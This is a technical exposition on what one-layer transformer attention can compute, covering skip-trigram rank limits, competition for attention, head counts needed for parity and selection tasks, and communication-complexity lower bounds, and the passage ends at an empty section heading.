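Each term is a table in which every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers, so it has rank at most 1. A sum of H such tables has rank at most H. The error-free table for "keep" has positive entries for "in mind" and "at bay" and zeros for "in bay" and "at mind". Its rank is 2, so one head cannot produce it. If k phrases share a source and have k different endings, the error-free table has rank k and needs k heads.

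Making the head wider doesn't relax this limit, because each source still has only one output-value column per head and so always pushes the logits in one direction. Width matters when the destination is fixed and the source varies. The output-value matrix of a head of width 64 can have rank 64, so the head can give 64 sources independent effects on the logits.

The rank limit applies to the exact table, and a model often needs only the right word on top. Wong proves that a table of rank 2 can have its largest entry in a different column for every row, however many rows there are. For example, two heads can handle "keep ... in mind", "keep ... on track" and "keep ... at bay". Let their attention weights on "keep" be about 1 and 0 after "in", 0.71 and 0.71 after "on", and 0 and 1 after "at". If the first head's entries for the three endings are 10, 7.1 and 0, and the second head's are 0, 7.1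 and 10, the sum is:

| Current token | mind | track | bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 10 | 7.1 | 0 |
| on | 7.1 | 10 | 7.1 |
| at | 0 | 7.1 | 10 |

The right ending leads by 2.9 in every row and has a probability of at least 0.90 among the three endings. With more phrases, the lead shrinks unless the logits grow. Wong's experiments on layers with at most four heads and six embedding dimensions are consistent with this. Layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 memorised tables of facts with a rank bound of 80 when the right answer only had to be the most likely one. When it had to reach a probability of 0.95, layers could memorise only tables with about one to two times their estimated rank.

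Small trained models also spread individual skip-trigrams across heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of informal research notes, describes one-layer models that had to learn several skip-trigrams with the same source and different endings. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models encoded each one across at least two heads. An analyst who looked at one head alone would see only part of each pattern.

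At first the team did not know what algorithm these models used. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains a simpler two-head version, which can fit a large number of such skip-trigrams with zero loss. In terms of the "keep" phrases, it works as follows:

| | "keep" appeared earlier | "keep" did not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | attends to "in", adds 6 to "mind" | attends to "in", adds 6 to "mind" |
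| Head 2 | attends to "keep", adds nothing | attends to "in", subtracts 6 from "mind" |
| Sum for "mind" | 6 | 0 |

After "at", the same two heads add and subtract 6 for "bay" instead. This construction doesn't violate the rank limit, because the derivation of that limit held the attention weights fixed, and here they change. The output-value column of "keep" is zero in both heads, so "keep" contributes nothing directly. It affects the output only by drawing the second head's attention away from the current token. The trained models divided the work less cleanly than this, and each head handled a subset of the skip-trigrams.

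### Competition for attention

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, constructed a task that depends entirely on such competition. The model sees the first three letters of one of four strings (ACQT, ADQF, BCQF or BDQT) and has to predict the fourth. When the second letter is C, the answer is T if the first letter is A and F if it is B. When the second letter is D, the answers are reversed.

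His solution uses one layer with two heads. At the current token Q, the heads have these scores and outputs:

| Source | Head 1 score | Head 1 raises | Head 2 score | Head 2 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

On ACQ, the first head has scores of −100,000, 0 and −100,000, so it attends to C and raises T. The second head attends to A and adds nothing. On BCQ, the first head attends to B and adds nothing, while the second attends to C and raises F. The other two strings work the same way with D in place of C.

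Smaller scores also work. If we replace the large numbers with 5 and −5, and C or D raises a logit by 4, the first head gives C a weight of 0.987 on ACQ and the second gives it 0.007. T's logit is then 3.9 higher than F's, so T has a probability of 0.98 if T and F are the only options.

No sum of skip-trigrams can solve the task. In such a sum, each earlier token makes a fixed contribution that doesn't depend on the other tokens. Let u be the first letter's contribution to the logit of T minus the logit of F, w the second letter's, and k everything that comes from Q. The four strings require

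```
ACQT:  k + u(A) + w(C) > 0
BDQT:  k + u(B) + w(D) > 0
ADQF:  k + u(A) + w(D) < 0
BCQF:  k + u(B) + w(C) < 0
```

Adding the first two lines shows that 2k + u(A) + u(B) + w(C) + w(D) is positive. Adding the last two shows that the same sum is negative, so no values satisfy all four conditions. The proof also covers patterns that depend on position, because u and w can be different functions. The task is a form of XOR, and this solution uses two heads, the fewest that can solve it.

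Reading skip-trigrams from these weights would be misleading. The first head contains "C ... Q T" and the second contains "C ... Q F", with equal scores and effects. Adding them suggests that C has no influence on the prediction. A and B have the highest scores, but they don't raise any logit.

Patterns that include two earlier tokens would solve this particular task. But Shlegeris argues that for any fixed pattern length, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute something that no sum of patterns of that length can.

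Trained models can also learn to exploit competition. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a two-head model that had to identify the unordered pair of signal tokens, each between 1 and 4, in its input. One head attended to whichever token came first in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other head used the reverse order.

When the input contained 3 and 4, the first head attended to 3. This meant that 2 was absent, so the head raised the pairs of 3 with 1, 3 and 4. The other head attended to 4, which ruled out 1, and raised the pairs of 4 with 2, 3 and 4. The correct pair, 3 and 4, was the only one that both heads raised. A single head of width 4 or more could also solve the task, so the model did not have to use this method.

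### The dispute over reading weights alone

Elhage and colleagues wrote that one can "simply read off skip-trigrams" from the two matrices, and compared understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression. They mentioned in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all the available sources. Shlegeris and some other readers took the main text to mean that the layer is mathematically a sum of skip-trigrams, but the four strings disprove this claim.

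Shlegeris further objects that someone who understands a parameter should be able to say what it does without knowing the other parameters or the data. C's score of 0 fails this test, because C gets almost all of the first head's attention when A comes first and almost none when B does. He also imagines a head that suggests related nouns in news articles. The head might attend strongly to Python keywords and write nothing when it finds them, which would switch it off in program files. One could not tell this from its skip-trigrams alone. He is therefore sceptical of any attempt to understand models without reference to their inputs.

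Chris Olah, one of the framework's authors, accepted the example and said he had not realised that competition for attention could produce this behaviour. He still regards skip-trigrams as the right units and compares them to proteins with different binding affinities. A protein with a high affinity can block another from binding. The table of affinities remains correct, but one still has to work out which protein binds in each mixture.

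Olah agrees that examples of a model's behaviour help an analyst, much as traces of a running program help someone reverse-engineer it. He also concedes that an analyst cannot tell from the weights that "keep ... in bay" is a mistake, since that requires knowing English. But he wants to know whether a model will be safe on unfamiliar inputs, so he worries about explanations that hold only on the texts an analyst happened to study. In what he describes as a very casual investigation, he once studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and began to find a partial explanation. It failed on the full range of text, where the same components were often mainly doing other things.

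In the four-string model, someone who saw only the four strings might conclude that the first head reads the second letter when the first letter is A. The weights show that the head reads C or D unless B is present. Both rules fit all four strings, but they differ on the input CQ, where the head would add nothing under the first rule but actually raises T. The full table of scores gets this right, which supports Olah's position. However, the table has only five source tokens. With 50,000, an analyst could not check every combination of competing tokens and would need to know which ones occur together, as Shlegeris maintains.

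There is little evidence on how much this matters in real one-layer language models. Participants in REMIX, a Redwood Research interpretability programme, tested how well bigrams and skip-trigrams approximate such a model. Shlegeris summarised their finding as "somewhat but not excellently", without giving figures. He added that he had seen no persuasive evidence that the approximation is or isn't useful for interpretability.

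Neel Nanda, another of the framework's authors, thinks it is clear that these models do more than add up skip-trigrams. He has conjectured several other things they might do. One is to control whether repeating a token increases a head's effect. Suppose a head attends only to a start-of-text token and to copies of some token A. If A scores 10 and the start token scores 0, a single copy gets nearly all the attention and further copies change almost nothing. If A scores 0 and the start token scores 5, one copy gets a weight of 0.007 and ten copies together get 0.06, so the head's effect grows almost in proportion to the count. The output-value entry for A could be the same in both cases.

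## Conditioning on several earlier tokens: how many heads a single layer needs

A single attention layer can condition its prediction on several earlier tokens at once, even with one head, although a skip-trigram contains only one earlier token besides the current one. All the sources of a head share one softmax denominator, so each source affects how much the head reads from the others. The number of heads limits which combinations of tokens the layer can tell apart, and for some functions the exact number needed is known.

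### One head that checks ten bits

Suppose the input is ten tokens, each 0 or 1, followed by a question mark, and the model predicts the next token from the position of the question mark. Rajaraman and colleagues construct a head that detects whether all ten bits are 1. The value at the question mark is 1 and the value at every bit is 0, so the head's output is simply the weight that the question mark gives to itself. The scores depend on a number R, which controls how sharp the detection is:

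| Source | Score | Score for R = 20 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bit that is 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the question mark | −R/2 | −10 | 0.000045 |
| a bit that is 1 | −R | −20 | 0.000000002 |

If all the bits are 1, the question mark has the highest score and keeps almost all of the attention. If even one bit is 0, that bit scores 10 higher than the question mark and draws the attention to its own position, where there is nothing to read.

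| Number of ones | Output |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9995 |
| 9 | 0.000045 |
| 0 | 0.0000045 |

For n bits, the output differs from the correct 1 or 0 by at most n·e^(−R/2), which is 0.00045 here. To check only some of the bits, one can lower the scores of the others by 2R, to −40 or −60, which is too low to matter.

This head works only if every bit occupies a position, whether it is 0 or 1. In ordinary text, a missing word has no position, so it can't draw attention away from other words. A head can still detect that two words both occur, as long as neither occurs more than once. It gives all source positions equal attention scores and assigns a value of 1 to each of the two words, −1.5 to a start-of-text token and 0 to everything else. The average value is then positive only if both words are present.

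### The decision as a sum of fractions

To study what several heads can do, we can write the model's decision without explicit matrices. The input is n bits followed by a question mark, and the possible outputs are 0 and 1. Let Δ be the logit of 0 minus the logit of 1. The model outputs 1 if Δ is negative and 0 otherwise.

In head j, let r_j be the exponential of a source's score, and let u_j be what the source would add to Δ at an attention weight of 1. The query-key circuit determines r_j and the output-value circuit determines u_j. Then

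```
Δ(x)   = Σ_j s_j(x) / d_j(x)
d_j(x) = r_j(?) + Σ_i r_j(x_i, i)
s_j(x) = r_j(?) u_j(?) + Σ_i r_j(x_i, i) u_j(x_i, i)
```

Each term in s_j and d_j depends on at most one bit, because the last token is always the question mark and so the query never changes. The denominators are positive because exponentials are positive.

The direct path receives only the question mark, so it would add a constant to Δ. Adding that constant to u_j for every source in one head has the same effect, since the head's attention weights sum to one. Rajaraman and colleagues use this to show that a constant threshold never changes the number of heads a function needs.

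Their model has no feed-forward block or layer normalisation. In their impossibility proofs, they let each combination of token and position have any vector, which is more general than adding a position vector to a token embedding. Their constructions use only additive embeddings.

### What one head can decide

With one head, Δ is s/d. Since d is positive, Δ has the same sign as s, which is a constant plus one contribution from each bit. The head therefore makes the same decisions as a linear classifier. Viswanathan and colleagues also prove the converse, that one head can compute any function a linear classifier can.

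The same holds for a larger vocabulary. All the logits share the denominator d, so the top prediction is the output token with the largest total of r·u over the sources. The query-key circuit can scale a source's contributions, but it cannot make them depend on the other sources.

This rules out XOR. Each bit's contribution appears once on both sides of

```
s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)
```

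XOR is 0 on the two inputs on the left and 1 on the two inputs on the right, so the left sum cannot be negative and the right sum must be negative. The four-string example gave the same contradiction for sums of skip-trigrams, but the argument here also covers competition for attention within a head.

Hsu and Xu (2026) recount a geometric version of the argument in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*. The head's output vectors for 01 and 10 lie on the line segment between its output vectors for 00 and 11, so a linear classifier cannot put the first two on one side of its boundary and the last two on the other. With positional information, 01 and 10 can have different output vectors that lie off this segment, but the equation above still applies.

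Checking that all ten bits are 1 is a linear task, so a head with equal attention weights could do it by comparing the average bit with 0.95. The sharper head's advantage is that the last bit's effect on its logits depends on the other nine bits. When the other nine are 1, changing the last bit from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0.000045 to 0.9995. When they are 0, the same change raises it from 0.0000045 to 0.0000050. In a sum of skip-trigrams, the last bit would have the same effect in both cases.

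A single head can therefore produce probabilities that no sum of skip-trigrams can, even though its top prediction is always that of a linear classifier. Its probabilities are also limited, because Δ exceeds any given number τ exactly when s − τd is positive, which is also a linear condition. The weights on the bits in this condition can depend on τ, whereas they would be the same for every τ if Δ were a sum of one-token contributions.

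The result depends on the fixed last token. If the input is two bits and the output is read at the second, one head can compute XOR. It gives the first position a score of 10 if the bits match and −10 if they differ, and the second position a score of 0. The value at the first position favours the output 0, and the value at the second favours 1. The head attends mostly to the first position when the bits match and to the second when they differ, so it gets all four inputs right. The decision is still linear once the last bit is fixed, but each value of the last bit can have its own linear classifier.

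### Why k heads cannot compute the parity of k + 1 bits

Rajaraman and colleagues define the head complexity of a function as the smallest number of heads with which one attention-only layer can compute it. They prove that k-bit parity has head complexity k by showing that k heads can compute it and that no smaller number can. The second part is easiest to follow with two heads and three bits.

First multiply Δ by both denominators. They are positive, so the result has the same sign as Δ:

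```
F(x) = s_1(x) d_2(x) + s_2(x) d_1(x)
```

Multiplying out the brackets then gives products of two factors, where each factor depends on at most one bit. For example, one product multiplies the term for bit 1 in s_1 by the term for bit 3 in d_2, so it does not depend on bit 2. Since there are three bits and only two factors, every product leaves out at least one bit.

Next add up F over all eight inputs, with a plus sign if the number of ones is even and a minus sign if it is odd:

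```
F(000) − F(001) − F(010) + F(011) − F(100) + F(101) + F(110) − F(111)
```

The eight inputs form four pairs that differ only in bit 2, such as 000 and 010. A product that leaves out bit 2 has the same value on both inputs of a pair, but the two values enter the sum with opposite signs, so they cancel. Every other product cancels in the same way across a bit that it leaves out, so the whole sum is zero whatever the weights are.

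If the two heads computed parity, F would be at least zero on the four even inputs and negative on the four odd ones. The sum would then be positive, which is a contradiction.

With k heads, each product has k factors, so it leaves out at least one of k + 1 bits, and the rest of the proof is the same. The proof does not depend on the embedding dimension or numerical precision, so increasing them cannot help. It requires only that the denominators are positive, that each term depends on at most one bit, and that the output depends on the sign of Δ.

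### Two heads that compute XOR

For the other half of the theorem one has to build a layer that works. Let c be the number of ones among two bits. Two heads can compute XOR with

```
Δ(c) = (49 + 13c)/(c + 1) − 96/(c + 2)
```

This equals 1, −1 and 1 for c = 0, 1 and 2, so the model outputs 0, 1 and 0.

Both heads give a 0-bit an unnormalised weight (the exponential of its score) of 1/4 and a 1-bit a weight of 5/4, so the two bits together have a weight of c + 1/2. The question mark has a weight of 1/2 in head 1 and 3/2 in head 2, which makes the denominators c + 1 and c + 2.

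In head 1, let each bit, whether 0 or 1, contribute 13 to Δ at full attention, and let the question mark contribute 85. Head 1's numerator is then 13(c + 1/2) + 85/2 = 49 + 13c. In head 2, let the bits contribute nothing and the question mark contribute −64, so head 2's numerator is −96.

| Ones | Question mark's weight in head 1 | Head 1 adds | Question mark's weight in head 2 | Head 2 adds | Δ |
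|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 49 | 0.750 | −48 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 31 | 0.500 | −32 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 25 | 0.375 | −24 | 1 |

In both heads, attending to a 0-bit has the same effect on the logits as attending to a 1-bit. The bits affect the answer only by drawing attention away from the question mark, which changes the two heads' outputs at different rates. An analyst who looked only at the output-value circuits would miss this and conclude that the model ignores the difference between a 0-bit and a 1-bit.

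Another two-head solution uses one head to detect whether both bits are 1 and another to detect whether at least one is. XOR is the second output minus the first. Hsu and Xu attribute this solution to earlier work by Viswanathan.

The fractions generalise more easily. For k bits, Rajaraman and colleagues give head j a denominator of c + j, for j from 1 to k. They then choose a polynomial of degree k that changes sign between each pair of neighbouring counts, and divide it by the product of all the denominators. The method of partial fractions splits the quotient into one fraction per head. The construction needs an embedding dimension of only k + 3. For three bits, these denominators give alternating values of 1, −1, 1 and −1 with

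```
Δ(c) = −63 + 264/(c + 1) − 1920/(c + 2) + 2280/(c + 3)
```

Any of the heads can absorb the −63. The largest number here is 2,280, compared with 96 for two bits, and the heads' contributions now have to cancel more precisely. When all three bits are 0, the middle fraction contributes −960, so an error of 0.2 per cent in it is enough to reverse the answer. Other attention weights might make the cancellation less sensitive to error, and the theorem assumes exact arithmetic.

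### Counting heads for other functions

Viswanathan and colleagues extend the exact head count to every function that depends only on the number of ones in the input. Their model, too, reads the answer from a fixed last token with a linear read-out, and it adds position vectors to the token embeddings. The number of heads needed equals the number of times the function's value changes as the number of ones goes from 0 to n.

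| Function of ten bits | Changes of value | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| all bits are 1 | 1 | 1 |
| more than half are 1 | 1 | 1 |
| exactly one bit is 1 | 2 | 2 |
| between three and six are 1 | 2 | 2 |
| parity | 10 | 10 |

All five functions depend on all ten bits, so the number of relevant tokens does not determine how many heads a layer needs. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, derived the result, and the researchers verified it with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Hsu and Xu independently found the same count for a model without position vectors.

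Multiplying by the denominators also gives a lower bound on the number of heads needed for other functions. It turns the decision of H heads into the sign of a polynomial of degree at most H. Computing a function therefore requires at least as many heads as its threshold degree, which is the smallest degree of a polynomial with the right sign on every input.

Sometimes it needs more. Viswanathan and colleagues give a function of ten bits with a threshold degree of 2 that requires at least three heads. To compute it, replace each 0 by +1 and each 1 by −1, and split the ten numbers into two groups of five. Multiply the sums of the two groups, and subtract three times their dot product. The function is 1 if the result is positive. This is a quadratic polynomial in the bits, but two heads cannot produce every quadratic. With a threshold θ, their polynomial is

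```
s_1 d_2 + s_2 d_1 − θ d_1 d_2 = d_2 (s_1 − θ d_1) + s_2 d_1
```

The right-hand side is a sum of only two products of linear functions, while a quadratic in ten variables can require more.

One can write any function of n bits as a sum of products of bits with whole-number coefficients. XOR, for example, is x_1 + x_2 − 2x_1x_2. A product of bits is 1 exactly when all of its bits are 1, which is what the head at the start of this section detects. To compute the function, Rajaraman and colleagues use one such head for each product, multiply its output by the coefficient, and add the results. There are at most 2ⁿ products, one for each subset of the bits. Viswanathan and colleagues use 2ⁿ − 1 heads.

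The coefficients also multiply the errors. For ten bits, their absolute values can add up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. With R = 20, the error bound for the whole sum would be about 27, which is too large to tell 0 from 1. With R = 28, it is 0.49, just small enough for a threshold of one half.

To show that almost all functions need nearly this many heads, Rajaraman and colleagues count how many different functions k heads can compute. The layer's behaviour depends only on the numbers r and u for each head, bit value and position, plus a threshold. There are at most 4kn + 2k + 1 of these numbers, however large the embedding is. For each input, the decision is the sign of a polynomial in these numbers, of degree at most k + 1. A theorem by Warren limits how many sign patterns such polynomials can produce, so k heads can compute at most 2^O(kn²) functions. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions of n bits, so almost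 all of them need at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n² heads.

The proof gives no explicit example of these functions. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a natural function that needs exponentially many heads. They also ask for a function that needs exponentially many heads in a single layer but only a modest number with a few layers. Parity solves neither problem, since it needs only n heads.

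A larger embedding cannot make up for missing heads. The decision depends on the token vectors only through their dot products with two vectors per head, one for the score and one for the effect on Δ. For functions with two outputs, Rajaraman and colleagues show that an embedding dimension of 2k + 1 is therefore enough for anything that k heads can compute, so two heads with 5 dimensions can make every decision that two heads with 5,000 can. A similar result holds for precision, but its bound on the number of bits grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so in practice it establishes little more than that finite precision is enough.

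### Selecting one of two tokens

Language models are rarely asked to compute parity, but one head also fails at a much simpler selection task. Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues (2026) call it the Endpoint Selection Problem in *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One*. The input is two different tokens followed by a selector and a fixed last token #, and the selector determines which of the first two tokens to output. The answer to "Rome Oslo 1 #" is Rome, and the answer to "Rome Oslo 2 #" is Oslo.

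Whether one head can do this depends on which pairs occur. The allowed pairs form a directed graph, with an arrow from the first token of each pair to the second. Tesfaye and colleagues prove that one head solves the task if the graph has no cycle, but fails if it has a cycle, however large the embedding dimension and precision are.

The condition follows from the linear form of a one-head decision. Since all the logits have the same denominator, the head predicts the output token with the largest total of one-token contributions. For each output token C, let t(C) be the contribution of selector 1 to its total minus the contribution of selector 2. If Rome → Oslo is an allowed pair, Rome must have the larger total with selector 1 and the smaller total with selector 2. Nothing else in the input changes, so

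```
t(Rome) > t(Oslo)
```

Allowing both Rome → Oslo and Oslo → Rome would require t(Rome) > t(Oslo) and t(Oslo) > t(Rome), which is impossible. A longer cycle such as Rome → Oslo → Lima → Rome is impossible for the same reason, since it would require t(Rome) > t(Oslo) > t(Lima) > t(Rome). If there is no cycle, we can rank the tokens so that every arrow points from a higher value of t to a lower one. The two tokens in the input then contribute equally to their own totals, and the selector breaks the tie.

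A one-head layer can therefore look as if it has learned to select by position when it has only learned a ranking. In the cycle of three cities, one head can answer five of the six questions correctly. It ranks Rome above Oslo and Oslo above Lima, and gets only one of the two questions about the pair Lima → Rome wrong. In general, the smallest possible error depends on the largest part of the graph without a cycle. Finding this part is a well-known hard problem, and Tesfaye and colleagues conclude that even approximating the smallest error is computationally hard.

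Two heads can solve the task for any graph by using competition for attention. Both copy whichever of the two tokens they attend to, and write nothing when they attend to a selector or #:

| Source | Score in head 1 | Score in head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| first token | 0 | −10 |
| second token | −10 | 0 |
| selector 1 | −10 | 10 |
| selector 2 | 10 | −10 |
| # | −10 | −10 |

On "Rome Oslo 2 #", the selector takes nearly all the attention in head 1, so head 1 writes almost nothing. Head 2 attends to Oslo and copies it. Tesfaye and colleagues show that two heads need only a constant embedding dimension and logarithmically many bits of precision.

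The training experiments agree with the theory. Gradient-based training reliably found one-head solutions for graphs without cycles and two-head solutions for graphs with cycles. On graphs with cycles, one-head models often did not reach the smallest error possible for one head. Unlike with parity, the extra capacity helped in practice as well as in theory.

The impossibility proof again depends on where the model produces its answer. Hsu and Xu point out that it no longer applies if the output comes from the position of the selector instead of #. The query can then depend on the selector, so one head can attend to the first token when the selector is 1 and to the second when it is 2. The theorem therefore may not apply to a trained model whose last token carries information about the task.

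Rajaraman and colleagues also study a harder version, in which the parity of k selector bits determines which token to output. This version needs exactly k + 1 heads, because the order of the two tokens acts as one more bit.

The same argument gives a bound for repeated lookups. In the sequence "b c a b a", the induction heads task asks for the token after the previous "a", which is "b". With two hops, the model then looks up what followed the earlier "b" and outputs "c". Tesfaye and colleagues prove that one head cannot do the two-hop task. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that m hops require at least m heads in a single layer, by encoding the parity of m bits as a sequence of lookups. The number of heads in the known single-layer solutions grows exponentially with m, so the true requirement could be much higher. For a single hop, the bound is only one head, and stronger bounds must account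 for dimension and precision.

### Finding the smallest and largest numbers

Sometimes one head is enough in principle but would have to be impractically large. Hsu and Xu consider a list of n numbers, each between 1 and M. One linear classifier has to determine the smallest number in the list from the layer's output vector, and another has to determine the largest from the same vector. A single head can easily handle either task alone by giving higher scores to smaller numbers or to larger ones, but these scores conflict when it has to handle both.

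If the head attends more to larger numbers, the smallest number gets a low weight, so its value vector has to stand out from those of all the larger numbers. If the head attends more to smaller numbers, the largest number has the same problem. Mixing the two orders doesn't avoid this, because any assignment of scores to M numbers contains about √M numbers whose scores only rise or only fall as the numbers get larger, by a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres. One of the two tasks is therefore always difficult for a long list of numbers.

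Let d be the length of the value vectors, p the number of binary digits after the point in each component, and ℓ the maximum length of a vector in the geometric sense. Hsu and Xu prove that one head needs

```
d (1 + p + log₂ ℓ) ≥ min( ⌊1 + √(M − 1)⌋, ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ )
```

For a hundred million possible numbers and a list of about 20,000, the right-hand side is about 10,000. Two heads, one for each task, can do this with 148 dimensions, whole-number components and vectors of length about 12, which makes the left-hand side about 680. With ten thousand possible numbers, the right-hand side would be only about 100, which is less than the two heads use, so the theorem proves the advantage only for very large problems.

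### What a nonlinear read-out changes

The exact counts so far assume that the model compares weighted sums of the heads' outputs. A feed-forward block after the heads can do more. Suppose one head attends equally to two bits and outputs their average m. The expression (m − 1/2)² − 1/8 is 1/8, −1/8 and 1/8 for zero, one and two ones, so its sign gives the XOR of the two bits, and one head is enough.

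Hsu and Xu measure this trade-off with a read-out that is the sign of a polynomial of degree D. To compute n-bit parity with H heads, one needs

```
D × H ≥ n
```

The reason is much the same as before. Clearing the denominators turns the decision into the sign of a polynomial of degree at most D × H in the bits, and parity requires degree n. Hsu and Xu also construct layers that attain the bound. For 64 bits, a linear read-out needs 64 heads, and a read-out of degree 8 needs 8 heads. For any other function that depends only on the number of ones, the function's threshold degree replaces n.

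Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, allows a rational read-out, meaning a quotient of two polynomials of degree at most p. His bound for h heads is

```
h × p ≥ n/4
```

In his model, the last token is one of the bits, so both the query and the source can affect each term. Each head is then a quotient of polynomials of degree at most 2 in the bits. The sum of h heads has degree at most 2h, and the read-out raises this to at most 2hp. A rational function whose sign matches parity must have degree at least n/2, so 2hp must be at least n/2, which gives the bound.

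With a linear read-out, p is 1 and Hsu's bound requires n/4 heads. The theorem of Rajaraman and colleagues gives a stronger bound, even though the last token varies. If the last bit is set to 0, the layer must still compute the parity of the other n − 1 bits with a fixed last token, which needs n − 1 heads. Using one of the bits as the last token therefore saves at most one head.

The assumptions behind the parity results differ in several ways:

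| Source | Last token | Positional information | Read-out | Requirement for n-bit parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues | fixed | any | linear | exactly n heads |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | fixed | added to the embedding | linear | exactly n heads |
| Hsu and Xu | fixed query | none | polynomial of degree D | D × H ≥ n |
| Hsu | one of the bits | any | rational of degree p | h × p ≥ n/4 |
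| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | one of the bits | any | fixed-size feed-forward block | impossible for all n at once |

Rational functions can approximate real feed-forward blocks, which are not themselves polynomials or rational functions. Hsu uses this to extend his bound to ReLU networks of width m and depth ℓ. If the depth is constant and the gap between the two answers does not shrink too fast, h·m^ℓ must grow almost in proportion to n. The theorem also requires bounded head outputs and bounded weights in the feed-forward network. It contains an unspecified constant, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular layer is large enough for, say, 50 bits.

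The growth in width is hard to avoid with one head and one hidden layer. The head can average the bits, and a feed-forward network whose width grows with n can then turn the average into an output that alternately rises and falls with each additional 1. A single head can therefore compute parity at any given length.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues instead fix the size of the whole layer and let n grow. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the average number of single-bit flips that change the output. This average is n for parity but at most √n times a power of log n for any fixed layer.

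The proof begins with the same fractions. Once the last bit is fixed, each coordinate of a head's output is a quotient of two linear functions of the bits. A layer of fixed size has a fixed number of these linear functions, however long the input is. The feed-forward block and the final choice of token amount to a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of fixed degree in these functions. A theorem by Kane limits the average sensitivity of each inequality to about √n, which also limits that of the whole layer.

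This growth rate is essentially the best possible, because majority attains it with one head. For 10,000 bits, majority has an average sensitivity of about 80, compared with 10,000 for parity. Majority's is lower because most inputs are far enough from an even split that no single flip changes the result. The theorem does not give the length at which a particular layer starts to fail, and it does not apply if the number of heads or the width of the feed-forward block grows with the input.

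## Showing that a task is beyond any small single layer

Some lower bounds, unlike the exact head counts for parity, hold no matter what the model computes from the heads' outputs. The method used to prove them also applies to many more tasks. It works by counting bits. Information about the other tokens can reach the last position only through the H heads, and each head outputs only a few numbers of limited precision. If a task needs more information than the heads can carry, no choice of weights can solve it.

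### One layer as a short message

Suppose two people, Alice and Bob, both know a layer's weights and the last token of the input. Alice holds some of the other tokens and Bob holds the rest. Bob wants to compute the layer's output at the last position. For each head, the weighted average of the values splits into his part and hers:

```
average = (N_A + N_B) / (Z_A + Z_B)
N_A = Σ exp(s_j) v_j      Z_A = Σ exp(s_j)      (sums over Alice's positions)
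```

Each score depends only on the last token's query and one source, so Alice can compute N_A and Z_A without seeing Bob's tokens. If her two sources have exponentiated scores 1 and 2 and values 3 and 0, she sends a numerator of 3 and a denominator of 3. If Bob's sources have exponentiated scores 1 and 4 and values 5 and 1, his sums are 9 and 5, and the weighted average is (3 + 9)/(3 + 5) = 1.5. Bob then computes everything else himself, including any feed-forward block.

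In the theorems, the values have d components, so Alice sends d + 1 numbers of p bits for each head, or H(d + 1)p bits altogether. To prove that a task is out of reach, one works in the opposite direction:

1. Choose a communication problem whose cost in bits is known.
2. Turn Alice's and Bob's inputs to that problem into tokens, with a last token that both of them know.
3. Check that the correct answer to the task on those tokens solves the communication problem.
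4. Conclude that H(d + 1)p is at least the known cost.

The main mistake to avoid is giving the last token only to Bob in the second step. Alice then could not compute her scores, and the message would no longer suffice.

Rounding also needs care, because a partial numerator can be much larger than the final average. Sanford and colleagues let Alice send N_A/Z_A and the logarithm of Z_A instead, each to 3p bits, and show that Bob's result is then accurate to within 2^(−p). Strobl, Angluin and Frank (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)*, bound the length of such a message by 3·H·d·p bits. With fixed-point numbers, Alice can avoid rounding, because a sum of T numbers of p bits fits exactly into p + log₂ T bits (*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, 2026). For 1,024 numbers of 16 bits, that is 26 bits. Either method changes the bit count by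 a modest factor.

### The induction task

The induction result relies on a communication problem called INDEX. Alice has k bits, and Bob has an index between 1 and k. After a single message from Alice, Bob must name the bit at his index. Alice must send at least k bits. With fewer, two of her 2^k possible strings would produce the same message, and Bob would answer wrongly for one of them if his index were a position where they differ.

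To turn this into an induction task, Sanford and colleagues interleave the two inputs. Alice's bits go into the even positions. Bob fills the odd ones with zeros, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, and another question mark ends the sequence. If Alice has 1011 and Bob wants the third bit, the input is

```
0 1   0 0   ? 1   0 1   ?
```

In the induction task, the layer must output the symbol that followed the previous question mark, which here is 1, Alice's third bit. A layer that always gets this right solves INDEX, so its message must have at least k bits. Since n = 2k + 1, the product H·d·p has to grow in proportion to n, even with a vocabulary of three symbols.

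The proof also shows why the task is difficult. The vector at each of Alice's positions contains the bit there and its position, but not the token before it. Her sums are the same wherever Bob puts his question mark, so they must preserve all her bits in case he asks for any one of them.

Two layers can do the task with H and d constant and p of order log n, because the first layer can copy each token's predecessor into that token's position. The message argument no longer applies, because after one layer the vectors at Alice's positions also depend on Bob's tokens, so she can't compute her sums alone. Sanford and colleagues also cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues, who could train two-layer models on a version of the task but had difficulty with one-layer models.

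Extending such bounds to deeper models takes a more elaborate game. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) describes one by Chen and colleagues, in which L + 2 players simulate an L-layer model in L rounds under strict limits on who may reply to whom. It gives lower bounds on H·d·p for models with a causal mask. Nobody can yet prove such bounds for models without a mask, even at constant depth. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that doing so would also imply a lower bound for a class of circuits on which the usual techniques have failed.

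### How long the input has to be

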